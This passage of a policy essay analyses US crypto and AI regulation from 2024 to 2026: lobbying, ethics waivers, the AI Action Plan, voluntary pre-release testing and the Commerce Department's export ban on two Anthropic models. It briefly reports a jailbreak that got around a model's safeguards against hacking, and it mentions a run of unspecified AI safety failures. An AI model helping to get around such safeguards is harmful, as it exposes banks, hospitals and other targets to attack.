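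These obligations are real, but a stablecoin issuer with good reserves has strong reason to want them, because the license makes its product respectable and makes entry more expensive for weaker competitors. George Stigler's theory of regulation predicts that industries will seek such rules. The rules may still help the public, which previously had almost no federal protection against a failed stablecoin.

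The law also forbids issuers to pay interest on stablecoins. Banks wanted the ban because customers might otherwise move their deposits. Ferguson and colleagues write that the ban was a major reason banking groups did not fight harder against the bill, but that it has already broken down because companies related to an issuer can offer returns that the issuer cannot. The banks and the crypto industry continued to argue over this in the next bill.

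The Clarity Act would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC, with the CFTC getting most of it. Opponents say the industry deliberately chose the weaker regulator, which the companies deny, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Coinbase's vice chair, Ryan VanGrack, told NPR before the vote that even people who hate crypto should want it regulated. The companies also wanted protection against a change of administration. Most of what the SEC has done for them since January 2025 is guidance or decisions not to sue, so a future chairman could apply Gensler's view to any new business.

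The House passed its version in July 2025 with 78 Democratic votes. In January 2026 the Senate Banking Committee called off a vote on a revised text after the bill lost the support of Coinbase and several important senators, according to Noosphere's *The Crypto Industry's Big Election Spending Highlights Political Risk of Super PACs* (2026). Bank and crypto lobbyists then spent months working on a compromise, with help from the White House. The committee approved the bill in May with the votes of all 13 Republicans and two of the 11 Democrats.

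On September 15, 2026, the full Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking up the CLARITY Act, short of the 60 votes needed, according to the roll call cited in EconoTimes' *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026). Democrats thought the bill was too lenient, in part because companies could sell something very like a share of stock and call it a token. Senator Cynthia Lummis, the bill's leading Republican supporter, says the text already covers anything "economically or functionally equivalent to a security".

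The bill had not passed by early December and will die on January 3, 2027, unless the Senate acts. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) rates a Democratic rewrite as more likely than passage this year. House Democrats are reportedly discussing a broader bill that would build on a proposed bill of rights for crypto investors.

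Coinbase helped stop a text it disliked in January, but in September the whole industry could not find the Democratic votes the Clarity Act needed. Some Democrats were open to crypto legislation, since eighteen Democratic senators had voted for the GENIUS Act the year before. Fairshake had $165 million ready for the 2026 elections at the time, but this was evidently not enough to win the needed votes, which suggests that money alone does not buy votes in Congress.

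### How much the money explains

The courts had given new leadership at the SEC good reasons to change its crypto policy. In August 2023 a federal appeals court found that the agency had acted arbitrarily when it rejected a bitcoin fund after approving similar funds based on bitcoin futures. In March 2024 a judge in Utah punished the SEC for misleading the court in a crypto case. A week before Trump's inauguration, another appeals court ruled that the SEC had not properly explained its refusal to write crypto rules. These rulings and the split decision on Ripple are reasonable evidence that Gensler's policy was legally vulnerable.

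They don't explain why the SEC abandoned its case against Coinbase. The judge had ruled in March 2024 that most of the case could go forward, and the judge in the Binance case did much the same that June. A jury had also found another crypto company, Terraform, liable for fraud. If the SEC doubted its legal theory, it could have let an appeals court decide, or dropped the Coinbase case in a way that allowed a later SEC to bring it again. Instead it gave up the claims for good. The SEC said in its court filing that it was ending the case to help reform its approach to crypto, not because of any judgment about the merits, which makes it hard to defend the dismissal as the correction of a weak case.

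The Senate's 60 to 38 vote on the custody bulletin and a House vote that same month are better evidence that crypto policy was changing before the election. The House passed a bill to divide crypto oversight between the SEC and the CFTC, with 71 Democrats in favor. Ferguson and colleagues write that "something changed" among House Democrats after the 2024 election, but their support on this question grew by only seven votes, to 78 for the Clarity Act in 2025.

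Both votes came after Fairshake had started spending, though. By May 2024 it had spent $10 million against Porter and said it would target Brown. Some Democrats may have voted against the bulletin because banks also disliked it, or because they thought it was bad accounting. Others may have feared similar spending against themselves. Tester's vote fits all of these explanations, and nobody outside his office can really tell which is right.

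Ferguson and colleagues tested whether crypto money affected how 212 House Democrats voted in 2025. Their model estimates the odds of a yes vote from a member's ideology, the district's wealth and Hispanic share, and the crypto money that supported the member over three election cycles, including direct contributions and super PAC spending. For the GENIUS Act, each extra $1,000 was associated with about 0.2% higher odds of a yes vote. An extra $100,000 was associated with about 22% higher odds, which would raise a 50% chance of voting yes to about 55%.

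That is not trivial, but more than half of the Democrats had received less than $10,000, which would raise the odds by only 2%. Ideology mattered far more, with a shift of 0.1 toward the conservative end of a scale from −1 to 1 multiplying the odds by about 2.7. The link between money and votes was weaker still for the Clarity Act. The model also can't show whether the donations or the support for crypto came first. Industry groups grade politicians on their support for crypto, and Fairshake says it picks candidates on that basis, so donations and votes would be correlated even if the donations changed no one's position.

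Some politicians do seem to expect campaign spending in return for their support. Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Republicans were furious that Fairshake had not yet named the races it would enter, after they had promoted the industry's bills. They were especially alarmed that it would not say whether it would oppose Brown, who was running again. Their reaction suggests that they thought they had earned the money, but it doesn't show that they would have voted differently without it.

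### The president's own tokens

Apart from campaign donations, Donald Trump had a personal financial reason to favor crypto. He had earned money from digital trading cards since 2022. In the fall of 2024 he and his sons launched World Liberty Financial, a crypto company that gives his family a large share of the proceeds from its token sales. Three days before the inauguration he released a meme coin, a token with no business behind it, under his own name. Reuters estimates that the family has made about $2.3 billion from its crypto ventures and that investors in them have lost about as much, according to Molly White, the researcher behind Follow the Crypto.

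An ordinary official with such interests would need an ethics waiver to work on crypto policy, but the president does not because the conflict-of-interest statute does not apply to him. The White House says that his children manage his businesses and that there is no conflict.

Trump had already made his promises in Nashville when World Liberty launched, so the company doesn't explain why he changed his mind about crypto. But its profits could still have affected what he did in office. The most troubling example involves Binance. World Liberty issued a stablecoin, USD1, in the spring of 2025, and an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi then used $2 billion of it to buy a stake in Binance. A stablecoin's issuer earns interest on the money behind it, so the deal was worth tens of millions of dollars a year to World Liberty for as long as Binance kept the tokens. The SEC dropped its case against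 Binance four weeks after World Liberty announced the deal. In October, Trump pardoned Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, who had pleaded guilty in the money-laundering case.

The SEC had already paused the Binance case in February and was dropping similar cases against companies with no known ties to World Liberty, so it might well have dropped this one anyway. The pardon is harder to explain as part of a general policy on crypto regulation, because Zhao had admitted failing to keep criminals' money off his exchange, and the administration said it still wanted to prosecute criminal uses of crypto.

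The family's profits also made legislation harder. Democrats held up the GENIUS Act for 11 days in May 2025, partly because of USD1. The final law restricts stablecoin business by members of Congress and senior officials, but the president and his family kept theirs. Fairshake had to report its donors to the FEC, and the inaugural committee had to report Ripple's gift. But people can buy Trump tokens anonymously and in any amount, and the purchases do not count as political contributions.

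## Federal AI safety policy since January 2025

AI developers had much less to undo than crypto companies, which needed the new administration to drop lawsuits and Congress to pass laws. Congress had never regulated the safety of AI models. Developers' main federal obligation was to report certain information to the Commerce Department under an executive order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Less than 17 months later, for quite different reasons, he signed an order inviting developers to give the government early access to their most powerful models.

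### What Biden's order required

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023, mostly told agencies what to study, write or buy. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies it as applying mainly to the government. The important exception was a reporting requirement based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president some control over industry for national defense. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the government how it was training the model and protecting it from theft. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of the time, at about a fifth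 of that threshold. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform 10²⁰ calculations a second. A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach the model threshold in about 12 days.

Under the order, a company that found a serious danger in its model had to report the test result but could then release the model without approval. The White House said in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun using its authority to collect this information. In September the department proposed a rule, which it never finalized, that would have made the reports quarterly. It estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to file them.

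The reporting duty ended with Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and the unfinished rule lost its purpose. Three days later, Trump signed a second order, reproduced by the online law library Counsel Stack, that required three White House advisers to review "immediately" everything agencies had done under Biden's order. One of them was David Sacks, the new special adviser for AI and crypto.

Many policies survived that review, mostly because they did not depend on forcing companies to do anything. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to test models, kept operating. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which let it test their new models before release, also stayed in effect. The department's voluntary guidance on the risks of generative AI remained available. The White House replaced Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI in April 2025, but the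 new rules still required agencies to have a chief AI officer and to take precautions with high-impact uses.

The party's own conviction best explains the revocation of Biden's order. Trump promised in Iowa in December 2023, five weeks after Biden signed the order, to cancel it on his first day, and the Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024. The best-known technology donors backed Trump after he had made that promise. Sacks hosted a fundraiser for him in June 2024, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz announced their support that July, a week after the party's platform committee approved the text. The largest developers also had no urgent reason to want the order gone, since several had already promised Biden in July 2023 to test their models and share information about the risks.

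Republican critics also doubted, with reason, that a law about wartime production could support a permanent reporting system for software, but no court ever ruled on the question. The Trump administration did not rely on that argument. It said instead that Biden's order put too many burdens on innovation, which is hard to reconcile with a reporting requirement that applied to so few companies.

### What the companies asked for in 2025

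Industry influence is easier to look for in the policy that replaced Biden's order, because companies' requests can be compared with the final text. Trump's January 2025 order called for an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The White House asked for public comments, received more than 10,000, and published the plan on July 23, 2025. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had all filed detailed requests in March.

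| Request | Who made it | What the plan did | Granted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal law overriding state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Andreessen Horowitz | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, but to respect "prudent" state laws | Partly |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Nothing | No |
| Faster permits and more electricity for data centers | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Proposed exemptions from environmental review and the use of federal land | Yes |
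| Easier chip and AI exports to friendly countries | Google, OpenAI | Promoted exports of complete AI systems, after the Commerce Department had dropped Biden's limits in May | Yes |
| Tighter limits on chips for China | Anthropic | Called for location checks on chips and new controls on chipmaking parts | Partly |
| Government testing for national security risks | Anthropic, OpenAI | Gave the job to the renamed AI Safety Institute, with no duty to take part | Yes |
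| Support for open-weight models, which anyone can download | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Endorsed them | Yes |
| Faster government purchases of AI | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Told agencies to buy and use more AI | Yes |
| Better data on AI's effects on jobs | Anthropic | Told statistical agencies to study them | Yes |

Six of the nine requests look like clear successes, but most were easy for this administration to grant. Trump had declared an energy emergency on inauguration day, so his administration needed no persuading to support more power plants (Anthropic wanted 50 gigawatts by 2027). The requests that failed or only partly succeeded were the ones that divided Republicans. Musicians, publishers and several conservative senators opposed free use of copyrighted work, and many Republican governors wanted to keep their state laws. In a speech the day the plan came out, Trump said AI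 companies could not be expected to pay for every article they learned from, but the plan left the question to the courts.

The companies also disagreed about export controls. Anthropic wanted stricter limits on chip sales, while Google complained that export rules put unfair burdens on American cloud companies. In the same month as the plan, the administration went against Anthropic's advice and agreed to let Nvidia resume selling China a chip whose sale it had blocked in April. The government couldn't grant conflicting requests, so a tally of requests will always make some companies look weak.

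Some parts of the plan were not in these requests. It directed federal agencies to buy only models free of "ideological bias" and the Commerce Department to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. No developer stood to gain much from these instructions. They matched what Republican politicians had said about technology companies for years.

OpenAI's comments also suggest that the party influenced the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. By March 2025, OpenAI was asking for a purely voluntary partnership that would give companies protection from state laws in return for taking part. The company may have changed its mind on the merits, but it plainly also knew which proposals the new White House would favor.

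The plan bound only federal agencies, and only as far as the White House insisted, but it could still affect companies. It included an instruction for the Federal Trade Commission to reconsider Biden-era cases that burdened AI companies, and in December 2025 the FTC canceled its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

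The Commerce Department had created the AI Safety Institute in late 2023 without a statute, so the commerce secretary could change its purpose with an announcement. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that censorship and regulation had operated for too long "under the guise of national security".

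CAISI's duties changed less than its new name suggests. It remained the companies' main contact for voluntary testing, with a narrower focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also took on evaluating foreign models, especially Chinese ones, and opposing foreign rules that the administration considered unfair to American companies.

In October 2024, more than 60 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, asked Congress to make the AI Safety Institute permanent. Developers benefit from dealing with a single office of technical experts and from having government test results to show customers. The new administration kept the part of the institute that industry valued, although following its own rhetoric might have meant closing it. It also dropped the word "safety" from the name, which pleased its supporters without harming the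 companies.

In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the center for evaluations before release, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the center. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the center had renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By then all five companies had agreed to some form of federal testing that the 2023 order had never required.

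### David Sacks's two jobs

Trump named Sacks his "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024. Sacks had become known at PayPal and was a founder and partner of Craft Ventures, a technology investment firm. He became a special government employee, a temporary status that let him keep his private job. According to a May letter from Elizabeth Warren (2025), the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, reports before the inauguration said the White House had scaled back the role because he did not want to give up Craft or go through Senate confirmation. Sacks said he would spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley.

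The White House gave Sacks two ethics waivers because his advice could change the value of his investments. The first, dated March 5, 2025, covered crypto. According to the waiver, he and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, of which at least $85 million was his. His remaining stakes in private crypto companies were less than 3.8% of his investments, which the White House concluded was too little to affect his integrity. It used similar reasoning in a second waiver, covering AI, later that year.

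A percentage is a poor measure of temptation for someone very rich. If a person's investments were worth $1 billion, 3.8% would be $38 million. Warren asked the Office of Government Ethics to provide the total value of Sacks's holdings, which the waiver did not give, and to publish his financial disclosure form.

In November 2025 The New York Times counted 708 technology holdings that Sacks still had, personally or through Craft, including at least 449 with ties to AI. The newspaper found that his disclosures listed hundreds of these as software or hardware companies, although the companies advertised themselves as AI businesses. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called his waivers "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She said they lacked any rigorous analysis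 and compared them to an advance pardon, because the government was promising not to prosecute conduct that the conflict-of-interest law would normally forbid.

Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments, including stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI, and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. But according to the first waiver, as quoted in Warren's letter, the White House had only consulted the office, and the decision was "within the sound discretion of the agency", which was the White House itself.

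The sales are a serious answer to the charge that Sacks took the job to get rich, but they don't address Clark's complaint about the process. Sacks still had more than 400 AI investments. Almost any general AI policy would have helped some and possibly hurt others, and nobody outside the White House could check which. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and an opponent of Sacks on AI, told the same reporter that the conflicts bothered him less than Sacks's judgment. Sacks had argued for light regulation long before he had any power over it, and he would probably have given much the same advice with no investments.

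Sacks's influence had limits even while he was in office. Trump put off Sacks's proposed order against state AI laws several times before signing it in December 2025. Sacks had more success with chips. The administration loosened Biden's restrictions on AI chip sales to China during Sacks's tenure, according to Reuters reporter Bose.

It is still unclear whether he kept to the 130-day limit. On September 17, 2025, the administration's 167th business day, Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other lawmakers asked him for a list of his working days. Craft said he was dividing his weeks to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only days on which he worked as czar. A true half-time schedule would have been legal, since it takes up about 125 of the roughly 250 working days in a normal year, leaving about five days for weekend and evening work. He could also have kept that schedule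 indefinitely. When he stepped down on March 26, 2026, he said he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, which suggests that he had been working more than half time.

Sacks moved to a new post as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of outside experts. He said the post would let him make recommendations on a wider range of technology. Ethics waivers are also easier to justify for members of such committees.

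Sriram Krishnan, the other main adviser from venture capital, attracted less attention. Trump chose him as senior policy adviser on AI in December 2024. He had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the firms whose requests appear in the table above. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, credits him with a central part in the Action Plan and with helping to broker the testing agreements of May 2026. His work on the agreements suggests that his role was not only to keep the government away from AI companies. In early June, Krishnan announced that he would leave at the end of the month and start an outside institution to work on AI policy.

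### An order canceled by telephone

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic refused to release a new model, Mythos, to the public because it was so good at finding vulnerabilities in software, including bank and hospital systems. Most of the administration's safety measures that year followed from Mythos or later incidents.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Does it bind companies? | Who issued it | What set it off |
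| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order on AI and cybersecurity | June 2 | No, only agencies | Trump, after talks among several departments | Mythos |
| Export directive | June 12, withdrawn June 30 | Yes, Anthropic | Commerce Department | A reported way around a model's safeguards |
| Testing framework | August, still unpublished on September 10 | No | Agencies named in the June order | The June order |
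| Order renaming AI | September 29 | No, only agencies | Trump | His preference for "Super Intelligence" |
| Accord on Super Intelligence | September 29 | Not legally | White House and six companies | A series of safety failures |
| Subpoenas | Confirmed in October | Yes, the companies that received them | Federal Trade Commission | Safety incidents and possible consumer protection violations |

The June order nearly failed. Officials had negotiated its wording for weeks and briefed the companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI had said they favored it, according to Fortune (2026). On May 20 the White House invited technology executives to a signing the next afternoon. It canceled the event about three hours before the start, when some guests were already on planes. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks, who had left his White House post eight weeks earlier,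 had called Trump that morning without the knowledge of the officials in charge.

Sacks passed on a worry, shared by some in the industry, that a voluntary review would become a license requirement and slow American companies while China caught up. The draft stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing or mandatory approval of new models. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the US lead over China.

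Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk also talked to the president. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that all three conversations took place between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but accounts differ on whether Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to him before or after he postponed the signing. One of Axios' sources gave a simpler reason for the postponement, that Trump "just hates regulation". Semafor reported that the critics also had allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff.

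The draft drew reasonable objections. It let the government have a model for up to 90 days before release, which is a long time in this industry. One critic noted that developers had recently released six leading models in three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but accepted that officials who help choose which companies get early access can favor some over others. An industry source asked Axios why the Treasury Department should lead the work on software vulnerabilities when other agencies had the expertise.

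Still, the timing makes this the clearest evidence of private influence on federal AI policy since 2025. Trump was ready to sign on Wednesday and refused on Thursday, though no new facts had emerged. The influence came from a few men who could call the president directly, and they opposed what at least two of the leading AI companies wanted.

The delay also lasted only 12 days. On June 2, Trump signed a nearly identical order in private. According to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, the government's period of access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The signed version also calls for consulting the commerce secretary, whereas the draft went directly to the head of NIST. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vance, thought Sacks had delayed the order but lost the argument. According to Constantin, the May testing agreements already had a 30-day window.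 If so, the change brought the order into line with existing practice and was even less of a concession.

The full text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a system that works roughly as follows:

1. The government develops a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
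2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask whether a model in development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

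News reports often described this as 30 days before public release. In the text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which could happen weeks before the public release, so a participating developer could wait more than 30 days to release publicly.

Trump's June order only partly restored the Biden policy he had revoked, although PPC Land, a marketing news site, called it a "full circle". Biden's order legally required companies to send reports, while Trump's lets them decline to take part. But companies that do take part give government experts the model itself to test, whereas Biden's order would have given the Commerce Department only the companies' accounts of their own tests. Senator Bernie Sanders said the new order did "almost nothing to protect Americans" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute,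 a free-market think tank, feared instead that officials would use a supposedly voluntary system to control much more than security.

### The export ban on Anthropic

Thierer's fear came true within ten days, though through a different law. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order relied on export controls, which govern sales of sensitive technology abroad. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, so the ban covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company could not separate its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

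The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known use of export control powers of its kind. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that blocked users from Fable 5's most dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique worked in only one narrow case and could get similar results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the same standard, applied across the industry, would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

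Many observers suspected the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. In February Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose" without exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which kept defense contractors from using its models on government work, and Anthropic sued. Sacks had accused it of being "woke" and of using fear to capture its regulators. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said he couldn't tell whether the ban was an attack on one company or extreme caution about national security.

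Later evidence doesn't settle whether the government acted out of a grudge against Anthropic. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, so a grudge would be a less complete explanation. But Anthropic received a legal order rather than a request. Anthropic had also made the government's case easier by publicly warning how dangerous Mythos was. A cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn said that a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release should expect a government to believe it.

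The department withdrew the ban after 18 days. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), said a license was "no longer required" for the two models. So the government had in effect imposed a license requirement on commercial AI models less than two weeks after an executive order stated that it created no such requirement. That statement covered only the order's own testing program, so the ban did not legally contradict it, but the distinction made little practical difference to a developer.

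Anthropic said during the dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence. The export ban had come in a letter without specific details, and the company had no public hearing. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without an orderly process, the response to a dangerous model would be "whatever a White House under immense political pressure can cook up". By June 12 the administration had signed an order to create such a process but had not yet set it up.

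### A testing framework that stayed private

The June order's 60-day deadline for the testing system passed on August 1. Three days later the White House met with AI executives to discuss the system, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026), and officials finished the framework that month. CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House had still not released it.

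The government has good reasons to keep the cyberattack test secret, since attackers could learn from a published test which abilities matter most, and developers could learn what to train for. Those reasons don't extend to the rest of the framework, such as how a company applies, how officials choose the trusted partners, and what happens to a company that declines. Because the system is voluntary, it did not have to go through notice and comment, and the public could not compare its terms with what the companies had asked for, as it could with the Action Plan. The companies, though, discussed the system with officials before it was finished.

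### Why the administration returned to testing

Voters had not asked for any of this in 2024, when the Republicans won after promising to repeal Biden's AI order. By May 2026, public hostility to AI was growing, including among Republicans. Days before the canceled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters called for mandatory tests of the most advanced models. Their pressure can explain why the White House wanted to act, but not why it chose a voluntary system.

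Industry influence explains even less of the return. Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, and the company had asked for government testing since at least March 2025. But a voluntary test for a few of the most capable models does little to keep small competitors out of the market. Anthropic's regulators also cut it off from federal contracts and then banned its best products for 18 days, which they would not have done if the company had captured them.

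The weakness of the existing policy best explains the shift. The administration had assumed that AI companies mainly needed the government out of their way. Then a developer announced that its own product, Mythos, could break into hospitals and banks, and the government had no settled way to examine it, warn the likely victims or decide who should have it first. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, calls the order a fundamental change from the earlier hands-off approach and traces it partly to Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who is responsible for the stability of the banks, became one of the government's strongest supporters of review. Lobbying in May delayed the new policy and shortened the review period, but it didn't solve the problem that had made officials want a review.

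The reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order might have given the government earlier notice of a model like Mythos, if Anthropic had trained it above the threshold and tested its hacking abilities. But the order gave officials no power to stop a release, and neither did the hands-off policy that replaced it.

### The accord and the subpoenas

On September 29, 2026, Trump brought the heads of the AI industry to the White House, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the events leading up to the meeting as the most alarming series of AI safety failures yet. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It also mentions future laws or regulations, without describing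 their contents. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

Like the promises Biden obtained from AI companies in July 2023, the accord is voluntary and includes outside testing. Three months after obtaining those promises, Biden issued an order that made part of them compulsory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the new accord only "a start", whereas Sacks, who was still advising Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Light self-regulation is close to what most of the signers had wanted since 2025, and Republicans had preferred it too, so the text does little to show whether the administration was influenced by the companies or acted on its own convictions. The accord's timing is more informative, because the administration asked for the new promises only after the failures had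 become public.

The same day, Trump signed an order telling agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order does not change what developers must do.

The Federal Trade Commission took a more forceful approach, using subpoenas, which companies can challenge but can't ignore. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency had opened the investigation that summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in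 expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be expensive and force it to change how it designs its models.

Probably no AI company asked for the FTC's investigation. It required no new law or rule because the FTC was using its existing power over unfair and deceptive business practices. Ten months earlier, the agency had canceled the Rytr order to relieve AI companies of a burden. Since the Supreme Court's June ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can fire any FTC commissioner at will, so a company that has quarreled with him has reason to wonder how independent the investigation is.

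The FTC's authority over deceptive practices could also give the September accord some legal force. The accord is only a promise, but if one of its six signers falsely told customers that outside evaluators had checked a model, the agency could sue the company for that statement.

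## The campaign to override state AI laws

No federal statute sets safety duties for frontier models, so the binding rules their developers face come mostly from the states. Because developers offer the same model nationwide and can't cheaply build a separate one for California, one large state can set a rule for everybody. In a letter quoted by S&P Global Market Intelligence, Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy complained that New York's AI safety law makes the state a "de facto national regulator". According to the same article, states enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, though most deal with narrower matters such as fake images or chatbots.

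A friendly administration can't easily solve this problem for the companies. The fight over California's net neutrality law showed that an agency usually can't override state law on a subject it has no power to regulate. AI companies therefore needed Congress to act. They also tried to weaken the state bills before the bills became law.

### What California and New York require

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for changes instead. Wiener accepted many of them that August, dropping a proposed new state agency and the attorney general's power to sue over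 careless safety practices before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost and might miss smaller models in dangerous uses. The criticism is fair but doesn't explain the veto very well, because SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, also selects models by the computing power used to train them. The two bills differed more in what they required of developers. Lobbying by the companies probably mattered, but several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed SB 1047.

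The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. The law mainly requires transparency. A company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that trains a frontier model must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and then follow it. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The company must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and send the state summaries of the risks from models the company uses only internally. The law protects employees who warn of catastrophic danger, but it does not let California stop a model's release.

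SB 53 lost one of its stricter provisions, annual audits by independent third parties, late in the process. The bill-tracking site LegiPlex lists the audits in its summary of an earlier version, but the State Assembly rewrote the bill on September 5, 2025, and the law that Newsom signed doesn't require them. Pressure from trade groups and the sponsors' wish to avoid a second veto may each explain the deletion. The advice of the expert panel that Newsom appointed after his veto doesn't explain it, because the panel had spoken well of outside checks on developers.

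Lobbying is easier to trace in New York. The state legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. One sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, later became a target of AI industry money when he ran for Congress. As passed, the bill barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after technology companies lobbied against it. She signed the original bill in December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it in the new year. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

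Hochul signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. It replaces much of the original text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The table compares the four versions.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
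| Which models or companies | More than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | More than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training costs | Closely follows California |
| Limits on the model itself | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; ability to shut down | None | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None |
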